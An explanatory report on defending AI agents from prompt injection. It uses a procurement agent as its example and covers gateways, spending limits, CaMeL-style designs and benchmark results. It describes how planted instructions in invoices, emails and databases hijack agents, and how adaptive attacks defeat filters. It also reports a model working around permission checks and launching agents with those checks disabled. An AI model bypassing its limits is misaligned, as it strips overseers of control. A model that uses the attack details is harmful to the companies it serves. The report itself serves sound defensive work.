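An investigator also needs to know what else the tracker influenced. CoSAI advises teams to preserve prompts and answers and to work out which decisions a compromised model affected. With these records, the company can search for every request that used the tracker since the attack began.

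### Simultaneous payments and new sessions

A daily limit is harder to enforce than a limit on one payment because the gateway has to keep a record of earlier requests. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a policy language built for this, and a way such a rule can fail, which AWS demonstrated with the language. An agent with a $5,000 limit sends three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when each request arrives, and all three go through. Adding up requests instead blocks the third. The pseudocode avoids this failure by counting pending payments.

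An approval can have the same fault. An example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* limits each approval to one transfer by checking that no transfer has completed since the approval. Two transfers sent together would both pass, because neither would be complete yet. The company's gateway should mark the approval as used when it accepts a request, without waiting for the bank.

AWS also warns that these limits apply within one session, and that the caller supplies the session's identifier. A caller can therefore reset the total to zero by starting a new session, so the company should keep the daily total in its finance system, across all sessions. If it wants two people to approve large payments, it also has to check that they are different people, since AWS's counting rule would count two approvals from the same person.

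Rules that depend on history have other drawbacks. According to InfoQ, they can take longer to evaluate as the log grows, and AWS's automated analysis of simple policies does not work on them. They also need a log that nobody can falsify, because an agent that could delete entries could hide a theft or, by deleting today's entries, spend its daily limit again.

### What the agent reads and where it sends data

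The payment is now fairly safe, but the agent can still read contracts. If a buyer in one division asks what another division pays for steel, the search service should check the buyer's access rights before it passes any contract to the model.

Sure argues that the same check should run at four points: when a system retrieves documents, uses its memory, calls a tool and takes an action. Memory is easy to overlook. If the agent saves a note about steel prices from the contract while working for one buyer, it could use that note to answer another buyer whom the search service blocks from reading the contract. Notes should therefore carry the access rights of the documents they came from.

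Access rights do not show whether a document is still valid. Sure describes a scenario in which a customer-support agent follows a policy that the company has since replaced. The procurement agent could make the same mistake with an expired price list, so the search service should also remove old versions.

Next, the company limits where the agent can send data. The agent may write to suppliers only at the addresses in the register, and it may visit only a few approved websites. The chat window should not load images from unknown web addresses, because an attacker can make a model put confidential text into an image's web address. The browser then sends that text out when it requests the image.

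Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker could use the agent's internal emails to ask an employee to approve something dangerous, even though the data stays inside the company. In the procurement example, the email might tell the finance team that the next Hartwell payment is urgent. Requests for approval should therefore come only from the gateway's queue, and finance staff should know to ignore any that arrive by email.

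These limits don't prevent all theft. The agent is allowed to email registered suppliers, and if one of them is dishonest, an injected instruction could make the agent hide confidential prices in its reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that attackers can use invisible characters, which even a person who reads the email may miss. The company can strip these characters automatically, but it can't recognise every way of hiding a price in ordinary words.

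### Approval by habit

If the agent handles 40 invoices a day and each takes three minutes to check, approving them takes someone two hours a day. At 400 invoices it would take 20 hours, and the finance team would start to click "approve" without reading. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider tired approvers a safety risk in their own right.

The gateway reduces this burden by blocking bad requests before anyone sees them. Finance staff no longer need to compare account numbers, because software does that better. They should concentrate on what the rule cannot check, such as whether the company needed 4,000 boxes. Showing on the screen how the invoice differs from the supplier's previous ones also helps.

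A manager can check whether approval still works by measuring how long decisions take. If the median is four seconds, nobody is reading the invoices. The company can also occasionally plant false invoices, for goods that nobody would plausibly have ordered, and count how many the approvers catch. It should have another way to stop payment on any they miss.

The company could exempt small payments from approval to save time. An attacker would then split a large payment into small ones, so the exemption needs its own daily limit. If payments under $200 need no approval up to a total of $1,000 a day, an attacker who controls the agent could steal at most $1,000 a day this way, and only by paying an account already in the register.

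### Keeping outside text away from decisions

The gateway checks each tool call after the model has chosen it. Another approach is to design the agent so that outside text has little influence on which calls it makes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any harmful action. All six limit what the agent can do.

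| Design | How it works | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The agent cannot interpret what it finds |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Outside text can still change the content of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as a number | A false document can still misreport itself |
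| Dual model | A planning model has tools but never sees outside text, and a reading model sees the text but has no tools | The reading model can still return false information |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | As above, and the program must anticipate every case |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message once it has turned it into a query | The answer ignores details that the query left out |

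The last design protects against a malicious user, such as a customer who tries to talk a sales chatbot into giving a discount. The others mainly protect against attacks contained in documents, emails and web pages.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known system of the "code, then execute" kind. Suppose the warehouse manager asks a CaMeL version of the procurement agent to pay Hartwell's latest invoice. The planning model sees only this request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program:

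```
invoice = find_latest_invoice("Hartwell Packaging")
amount  = reading_model("What is the total?", invoice)
account = supplier_register("Hartwell Packaging")
pay_invoice(account, amount)
```

An ordinary program called an interpreter then runs these lines. The reading model receives the invoice and returns a total, which the interpreter stores without showing it to the planning model. If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to email all contracts to a stranger, the instruction can change the total but can't cause the email to be sent, because none of the lines sends email and the reading model has no tools.

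A false total could still cost money, so CaMeL also labels each value. The label records where the value came from and who may read it, and stays with the value as it moves through the program (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives the example of an email address that a reading model takes from an untrusted message. The address is still marked as untrusted when the program is about to use it as a recipient. The company could have the interpreter refuse any payment whose account number came from an email, or require approval when the amount came from an invoice.

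This protection makes the agent less useful. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 112 multi-step professional tasks, in which one agent delegates work to four specialists. With CaMeL on every agent, the share of tasks completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. If its work resembles the benchmark, a company that switched to CaMeL could expect people to take back roughly one task in eight to one in five.

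Much of this loss occurs because CaMeL's planning model must write the whole program before any tool returns a result, whereas a normal agent chooses what to do with a search result after receiving it. To let the model plan for outputs in advance, Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of the output to every tool. CaMeL was also significantly slower in the *ToolFence* (2026) tests than defences that only filter text or add a prompt.

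Some tasks do not fit the design. If a manager tells the agent to read a supplier's email and do whatever the supplier asks, no design can let the agent follow that instruction while preventing the email from determining its actions. The manager would have to name the permitted actions, such as sending a copy of an order or confirming a date.

CaMeL can also fail when one agent passes work to another, which matters for the procurement agent because other agents rely on it. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL: one coordinated the work, one read the database and one sent messages. They asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, but an attacker had left an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent never read the instruction, but it put the summary into its request to the messaging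 agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request, including the attacker's instruction, as coming from its user, and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

The proposed remedy gives each agent separate inputs for instructions and data, and has the interpreter refuse any instruction that contains text from a tool. This lowered the completion rate by another 3.2 points on average. Outside data can still decide which branch of a program runs. For example, if the program pays when an invoice is "correct" and otherwise asks a person, a false invoice can trigger the payment, although it can't add a step to the program.

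A company that buys its procurement agent can't redesign it, but it can ask the vendor which of these designs the agent uses. It may also be able to add a simple map-reduce step in front of the agent. A separate model reads each invoice and passes on only a supplier number, an order number and an amount, and ordinary software rejects anything else. Invoices nearly always contain these fields, so the agent loses little. The same step would work badly for contract negotiations, where the wording matters.

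### The order of work for a firm starting from nothing

Few firms know their AI systems as well as this example assumes. Once a firm has restricted the agents it knows can make payments, it has to find out what other AI systems are running.

A firm can begin looking for the AI tools its staff use in its network, login and expense records. Network logs show which AI services company devices contact. Login records show which outside applications staff have connected to their work accounts, and would probably have revealed Vercel's link to Context AI. These records miss AI use on personal phones, and they may miss an AI feature inside approved software, since its traffic can look like the rest of the product's. A staff survey may uncover some of this use if the firm promises not to punish honest answers.

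The firm then makes a register of its AI systems. Each entry should list the system's owner, the data the system can read, the actions it can take and the keys it holds. Registers go out of date quickly, so the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regularly comparing the register with the agents that are actually running. The firm can make the register more reliable by issuing keys only to registered systems. Teams then have a reason to register a new agent, because it won't work otherwise.

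The next step is to reduce access. An administrator can compare each agent's permissions with those it used in the past month and remove any it didn't use. This may remove a permission that the agent needs only for a quarterly report. If restoring it takes a week, a manager will demand all the removed permissions back permanently. The cuts are more likely to last if the administrator can quickly restore a single permission.

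New limits on tools can run in a trial mode, where the gateway records the requests it would have refused but lets them through. The trial shows whether a rule would block legitimate payments. But a gateway in trial mode stops nothing, even though it looks like enforcement on a diagram, so the firm should set the date for switching to refusal before the trial begins.

Logs are useful only if someone reads them, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that agents produce large, repetitive logs that make important signals hard to find. Reviewers can start with refused requests. If agents make 10,000 tool calls a day and the gateway refuses 0.2%, a person has 20 entries to read. The firm can check that someone reads them by sending a forbidden request from a test account and timing how long it takes for anyone to ask about it. Reviewing refusals misses attacks that stay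 within the rules, so someone should also review a random sample of allowed requests.

Testing is the last step, but the firm should repeat it after every change, because a new tool or a new version of the model can undo earlier work. The tests should include routes that bypass the gateway. A test that only goes through the gateway would not reveal that the agent's old key still works.

The agent can gain independence as it passes these tests. Tuan and Sanyal define four levels. At the first level, the agent only makes suggestions. At the second, it proposes plans for approval. At the third, it acts within set limits and asks when unsure, and at the fourth, it acts alone and reports afterwards. They require more tests and a higher pass mark at each level, but let the firm's engineers set both numbers. The procurement agent could begin by preparing payments for an employee to make, which would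 already save much of the work.

### Measuring coverage

A firm can track its progress by measuring the share of its AI systems in use that reach sensitive data and actions only through an enforcement point. An agent whose payments go through the gateway but whose emails go straight to the mail server should not count.

The hard part of measuring coverage is dividing by the number of AI systems in use rather than the number in the inventory. Suppose that 200 systems are in use, 120 of them are in the inventory and 60 pass through an enforcement point. The firm will report coverage of 50% (60 out of 120), but the true figure is 30% (60 out of 200).

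The firm does not know about the other 80 systems, but it can estimate how many there are by comparing two independent searches. Suppose it finds 100 systems in the network logs and 40 in the login and expense records, with 20 appearing in both, which gives the 120 in the inventory. Half of the 40 systems in the login and expense records also appear in the network logs, so the network logs probably cover about half of all systems. The estimated total is therefore 100 × 40 ÷ 20 = 200.

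This estimate is probably too low. It assumes that a system in one set of records is no more likely than any other system to be in the second set, but a paid tool on a company laptop will often appear in both, while a free chatbot on a personal phone will often appear in neither. Even so, reporting an estimate of 200 is more honest than treating 120 as the total.

The reported figure also discourages managers from looking for more systems if their bonuses depend on it. If the firm finds 40 more, reported coverage falls from 50% to 37.5%, although nothing has become less safe. Reporting the estimated total as well removes most of this incentive, because finding a system that the estimate already includes doesn't lower coverage measured against that total.

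In a single percentage, a chatbot that drafts birthday messages counts as much as an agent that pays suppliers. The firm could reach 60 covered systems by choosing the easiest ones. It should report separately on systems that can move money, change important records or send confidential data outside. If there are ten of these and four pass through an enforcement point, the board should see the 40%, along with the names and owners of the other six.

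## Do these controls reduce harm?

Laboratory tests show that some controls stop attacks on AI agents, but the evidence that they reduce companies' losses is much weaker. Researchers can run the same attack with and without a defence, so they can attribute a difference in the results to the defence. But they test agents in simulated offices and banks, so they can't measure actual financial losses. Studies of real companies do measure those losses, but companies that adopt a control differ from the others in many other ways, so the control may not be what explains a difference in losses.

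### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Many of the laboratory tests use AgentDojo, a free set of simulated workplaces from ETH Zurich. An agent receives an ordinary task, such as paying a bill, and while doing it reads a message or document containing a planted instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out that instruction. Researchers also measure the agent's usefulness, the share of ordinary tasks it completes.

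An agent's measured resistance to hijacking can depend heavily on which attacks are used. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks using a sample of the simulated office tasks and tested them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three simulated workplaces.

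CAISI tried to get an AI agent to take five harmful actions. The average success rate was 57% on the first attempt and 80% after 25 attempts, but it varied widely by action. The agent often ran a malicious program but seldom completed a longer sequence that ended in stealing and deleting the user's largest files. A company that looks only at the average could overlook the action that would harm it most.

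These tests measured the model's own resistance, without an added defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of them against prompt injection. It used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker changes the attack after seeing how the defence responds. On AgentDojo, two defences that rearrange the prompt to emphasise the user's request had let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks beat both more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Three filters failed against more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and a fourth, PIGuard, failed against 71%.

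These attackers had plenty of computing power and could tell from the filters' confidence scores how close each attempt had come. A criminal would often lack these advantages. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence can fail, not how much effort it takes to break. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

A weaker attacker also does well. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models, using an automated attacker that sees only whether an attack worked and gets six rounds to improve it. With no defence, this adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model. The table gives results for four defences on GPT-4o-mini, but the losses of usefulness for the two filters and Progent cover all five models.

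| Defence | Method | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters incoming text | 0% | 28.0% | A quarter to a half |
| ProtectAI | Filters incoming text | 7.2% | 15.4% | A quarter to a half |
| DRIFT | Limits tool calls and uses a model to judge instructions | 2.6% | 6.4% | 18 points |
| Progent | Limits tool calls to those that fit the request | Low | 7.7% | Up to 7 points |

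A buyer who saw only the fixed-attack results would choose PIGuard, which was the worst of the four against an attacker who adapts. PIGuard also stopped the agent from doing a large share of its ordinary work, because it removed harmless text that the agent needed. Some of the researchers had helped to design PIGuard, which makes their unfavourable result more credible. Some had also designed ROPE, another defence in the study. ROPE did well, so an outside team should repeat that test.

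A good score may also be due mostly to the model rather than the defence. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any product tested on that model against that attack would have scored well. A vendor's test result therefore needs to be compared with the result of the same attack on the same model without the product.

Attacks also succeed less often when the user's request is specific. With PIGuard in place, adaptive attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the request spelled out the action and all its details, but 54.2% of the time when it left the choice of action to a document, as in "do everything on my to-do list". An attacker can disguise an instruction as an ordinary entry on such a list, leaving a filter nothing suspicious to detect. Training staff to give agents specific requests would cost little, but the requests tested were simulated,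 and nobody measured whether employees would keep making specific ones.

### Defences that limit what an agent can do

Defences that restrict an agent's actions did better than filters in these tests. Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL, which separates the planning model from outside text, was the most effective overall, but it also reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models. Attacks succeeded no more than 11% of the time against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE for any type of request.

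*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent separately in three simulated applications. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 58% of the time in the chat application, 19% in the bank and never in the office. With Progent, the average success rate fell to 4.2% for a standard attack and 2.6% for an adaptive one. The paper warns that the lower figure may only mean that the adaptive attack was weak, since an adaptive attack should normally do at least as well as a standard one.

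Progent made the agents much less useful under attack. The chat application's agent completed 20.8% of its tasks, down from 47.5% without Progent, and the office agent completed 28.5%, down from 56.3%. The office agent had resisted every attack without Progent, so the defence prevented no attacks in that test. The defended agents also made about 15 times as many calls to a language model. Ma and colleagues found that the same defence reduced usefulness by at most 7 points, but they tested other models and measured usefulness without an attack. A company would have to measure the loss on its own tasks.

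Simple checks in ordinary software can work very well when the rule they enforce is precise. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried for hundreds of rounds to make a model reveal secrets it had been given. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Application code that checked each answer before the user received it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks, so the true leak rate for attacks of that kind was probably below 0.02%.

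That result is impressive but narrow. A program can search for a secret that is a fixed string, such as a password, but a merger plan has no fixed form, so a model can reveal it in words the program isn't set to look for.

Small samples make it hard to rank the defences. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), newly written attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence, 7.5% with a filter called PromptArmor and 2.5% with CaMeL. Usefulness was 90% with PromptArmor and 27.5% with CaMeL. PromptArmor seems to offer the better trade-off, but the test probably included only about 40 cases, since all the reported rates are multiples of 2.5%. That would mean seven, three and one successful attacks. The gap between three and one could easily be due to chance, although the difference in usefulness is far too large for that. The attacks were also not rewritten to defeat each defence in turn.

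None of these experiments tested a complete set of controls like the procurement agent's. The agent's central rule compares two account numbers, so it is more like the check for a fixed secret than like a filter. The rule should therefore be reliable, but this is an inference from how it works. A faulty supplier register or a forgotten key would undermine the rule.

### Results for current models

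Developers have made their newest models much harder to trick. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a large public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in its final answer. Participants succeeded against every model, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

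These rates depend on what counts as an attempt. Of all attempts, 3.2% succeeded, but the organisers judged only the 67,634 that participants chose to submit, and 12.8% of those succeeded. The participants also knew more than most real attackers would, because they could read the conversation and knew which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often companies suffer them.

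CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat a resistant model often worked on weaker ones too, while the reverse was much less common. A company that saves money by using a less resistant model may therefore be exposed to attacks that criminals developed for a more resistant one.

The choice of model can change the risk of a successful attack tenfold. Schneier on Security reported in July that attackers on a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models have improved further. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to that date on a similar external benchmark. OpenAI considers GPT-6 Astra significantly more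 robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 agents across 129 browser scenarios. These scenarios are not a random sample of real attacks, because an attacker can look for one that the testers left out. Even with a random sample, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3%.

Added safeguards measurably reduce successful attacks on current models, but the reduction can be modest. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated software through a graphical interface, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. That is a reduction of about a quarter, in one of the settings where the model was weakest.

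Results also vary by task. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) cites tests in which models answered questions from documents containing injected instructions. The attacks succeeded 70% of the time against GPT-5 and 31% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Gray Swan's competition, which included models from the same two families, no model's attack success rate exceeded 8.5%. A company with a document assistant should not rely on its model's score as a coding agent.

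Even a failed attack can do damage. In *INFUSE* (2026), attackers compromised Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 8.4% of runs, but its task completion rate fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when it was under attack. An attacker may therefore be able to disrupt a company's customer service even if the agent doesn't follow the attacker's instructions.

Developers have also begun to invite outside tests before release. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists two Gray Swan prompt-injection tests, including a public bug bounty, among the external checks on the company's first open-weight model. But even a more resistant model needs limits around it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* concludes that agent safety still depends on permissions, and recommends that application code check every tool call against the user's rights.

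### What breach costs can show

The best-known field figures come from IBM's 2026 study of breached organisations, in which the average breach cost $4.99 million. ComplexDiscovery reports that secure development practice, which builds security checks into each stage of writing and running software, was associated with costs $253,805 below that average, and identity and access management with costs $225,622 below it. Each difference is about 5% of the average cost.

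Neither figure measures the effect of a control, because firms with mature security programmes are more likely to adopt good access management, and they also have practised incident teams, better backups and lawyers who know how to handle a breach. Those advantages could make their breaches cheaper even if access management had no effect.

An invented example shows how large this distortion can be. Half of all firms are mature and have breaches that cost $4.6 million each. Breaches at the other half cost $5.4 million, so the average breach costs $5 million. The control has no effect on cost, but 80% of the mature firms use it and 20% of the others do. Among firms with the control, the average breach costs 0.8 × $4.6 million + 0.2 × $5.4 million, or $4.76 million. The control would therefore appear to save $240,000, almost exactly what the study found for its two leading factors.

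The study also examines each factor separately, so a firm that adopts both practices can't add the two figures. IBM writes of "average savings" of $1.93 million from using AI and automation in security, but ComplexDiscovery points out that the study does not adjust for the maturity of firms' security programmes, which may explain both the use of these tools and the lower costs.

Average cost per breach is a poor measure of prevention because it can rise when a control stops small breaches. Suppose a firm would have nine breaches that cost $100,000 each and one that costs $5 million. A control that stops the nine small ones saves $900,000 but raises the average from $590,000 to $5 million. The figures for secure development and access management also concern a firm's systems in general, not limits on what an AI system can do.

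### What stronger field evidence would need

Insurers have records of both customers that make claims and those that don't, so they avoid the biggest flaw in a study of breached firms, which is the lack of unbreached firms for comparison. To test whether the controls reduce harm, an insurer would have to know which customers enforce limits on their AI. It could not learn this from the questions underwriters ask about models and accuracy. It would also need to check customers' answers. Even then, better-run firms would be more likely to have the controls, so fewer claims among firms with controls could reflect better management.

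A before-and-after study compares each firm with itself, so lasting differences between firms don't distort the result. But it can't separate a control's effect from the effects of other changes made at the same time. If a company installs a gateway in June and switches to a much more resistant model in July, fewer incidents in the autumn could be due to either. AI use and attacks are both growing, so incidents could also rise after a company installs a control that works.

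Staged attacks on companies' own systems, which some organisations in IBM's study already carry out, would help too. Pooled results would show whether attacks that succeed in simulated workplaces also succeed against real permissions and staff, and whether a fix still works three months later. Companies have good reason not to publish their weaknesses, but a neutral organisation could publish totals without naming the companies.

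Monitoring agents in daily use can reveal failures that laboratory tests miss. In its own use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases where the model worked around broken permission checks, and very rare cases where it started other agents with those checks switched off. In these cases, the model was trying to finish the user's task. They made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, but at a million outputs a month that could still mean dozens of cases. An agent should therefore be unable to turn off the check that limits it. This evidence shows one way that enforcement fails, but it doesn't measure how much harm enforcement prevents when it works.

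### Do controls backfire or cost too much?

Critics argue that strict controls lead employees to use AI secretly. This can happen when a control makes the approved tool worse. DRIFT reduced the share of tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70.2% to 45.6%, and an employee whose assistant fails more than half the time has a good reason to open a personal account. Suppose a control removes 80% of the risk in the approved tool, but each task done in an unapproved tool is three times as risky as it was in the approved tool before the control. The whole benefit would disappear if about 29% of the work moved to unapproved tools.

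Many limits give employees no reason to switch to unapproved tools. A warehouse manager doesn't need an agent that can change a supplier's bank details, so a gateway that blocks this will rarely interfere with the manager's work. The risk that other limits will make employees switch is a reason to restrict dangerous actions instead of slowing down every request, and to watch traffic to unapproved tools after each new restriction. If that traffic rises sharply, the company should change the control or improve the approved tool.

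A second worry is that compliance replaces security. A company buys a filter because an audit requires one, then stops checking whether it works. The laboratory results support this concern. PIGuard had a perfect score on the fixed attacks but failed 28% of the time once the attacker could adapt. An annual audit that repeats the same questions is also a fixed test, so it may miss the same kind of failure.

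Dropping requirements would not solve that problem. Someone who has to confirm that every database requires a login may well find one that doesn't, like the one in the DeepSeek case. Requirements are most useful when they specify a result that an outsider can check. An auditor could log in with an agent's key and request a forbidden payment, then try different requests the next year. This would still test only what the auditor thought of, so staged attacks by people who choose their own methods remain necessary.

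Some controls cost more than the losses they avert. For example, if an agent has a 2% yearly risk of a $5 million loss, a defence that halves the risk is worth up to $50,000 a year. If the agent handles 200,000 tasks a year at 10 cents each in model fees, and the defence requires 15 times as many model calls, fees rise from $20,000 to $300,000. The defence would be worth the extra $280,000 only if the yearly risk were above 11.2%, even before counting the tasks that the agent no longer completes.

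Removing a permission that the agent never uses may take an administrator an hour, and it is worth doing at almost any level of risk. A company can therefore accept the objection and still begin with the limits that take little work. The calculation also leaves out losses that fall on other people. When a bank's customer records reach an unapproved chatbot, the customers have to watch for fraud in their names, and most of that burden never appears in the bank's accounts.

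### A study that could settle the question

A convincing study would recruit companies that already plan to put their agents behind an enforcement point, then randomly assign half to install it now and half to wait a year as the comparison group. Random assignment would spread firms with mature security and careless firms across both groups, which IBM's study could not do. A year's delay is acceptable if installers are scarce anyway, but no firm should have to leave a database open or a known fault unfixed for the sake of the experiment.

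The main outcome should be harm, not the number of blocked requests. Researchers would count confirmed cases in which an AI system disclosed data, changed a record or moved money without authorisation, and add up the losses. They would also record how many tasks the agents complete and how much work moves to unapproved tools, because a control that prevents theft by making staff abandon the agent is of little use. They should publish these outcome measures before the study starts so that nobody can choose the most favourable one afterwards.

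Serious incidents may be rare, in which case the study would have to be large. If 4% of firms without the controls have a serious incident in a given year, and the controls halve that rate, the study would need about 1,140 firms in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 20% without the controls and 10% with them, about 200 firms in each group would be enough. Nobody knows the true rate for ordinary firms, so a pilot would have to estimate it first.

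Differences in detection could distort the result. Enforcement points keep logs, and firms with better logs find more incidents. Suppose the controls cut the share of firms with an incident from 4% to 2%, but firms with the controls notice 80% of their incidents and the others notice only 40%. Then 1.6% of firms in each group would report an incident, and the controls would appear to have no effect. All firms would need the same logging before the draw, and the researchers should plant harmless test incidents to measure how many each group finds.

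The study also needs a common way to report incidents. Each report should state what the AI system could access, which limits were in place, whether the harmful action passed through an enforcement point or bypassed it, and what the incident cost. Firms without incidents would also have to report how many systems they run and how many actions their agents take, because incident counts are hard to interpret without those totals. Bitdefender's survey suggests that many companies keep incidents quiet, so reports should go confidentially to an independent body, with a legal guarantee that regulators won't use them to impose fines.

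Staged attacks could give an earlier answer. Every three months, testers would attack the agents in both groups, adapting to the defences they met and aiming at harmless targets such as a dummy account. With hundreds of attempts per firm, a difference between the groups would appear long before there were enough real incidents to compare them. Researchers would later use the real incidents to check whether firms that resist the testers also lose less money.

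An insurer could pay for a smaller version by offering a discount to customers that accept a random installation date and share their logs. The insurer would learn which controls deserve a lower premium.
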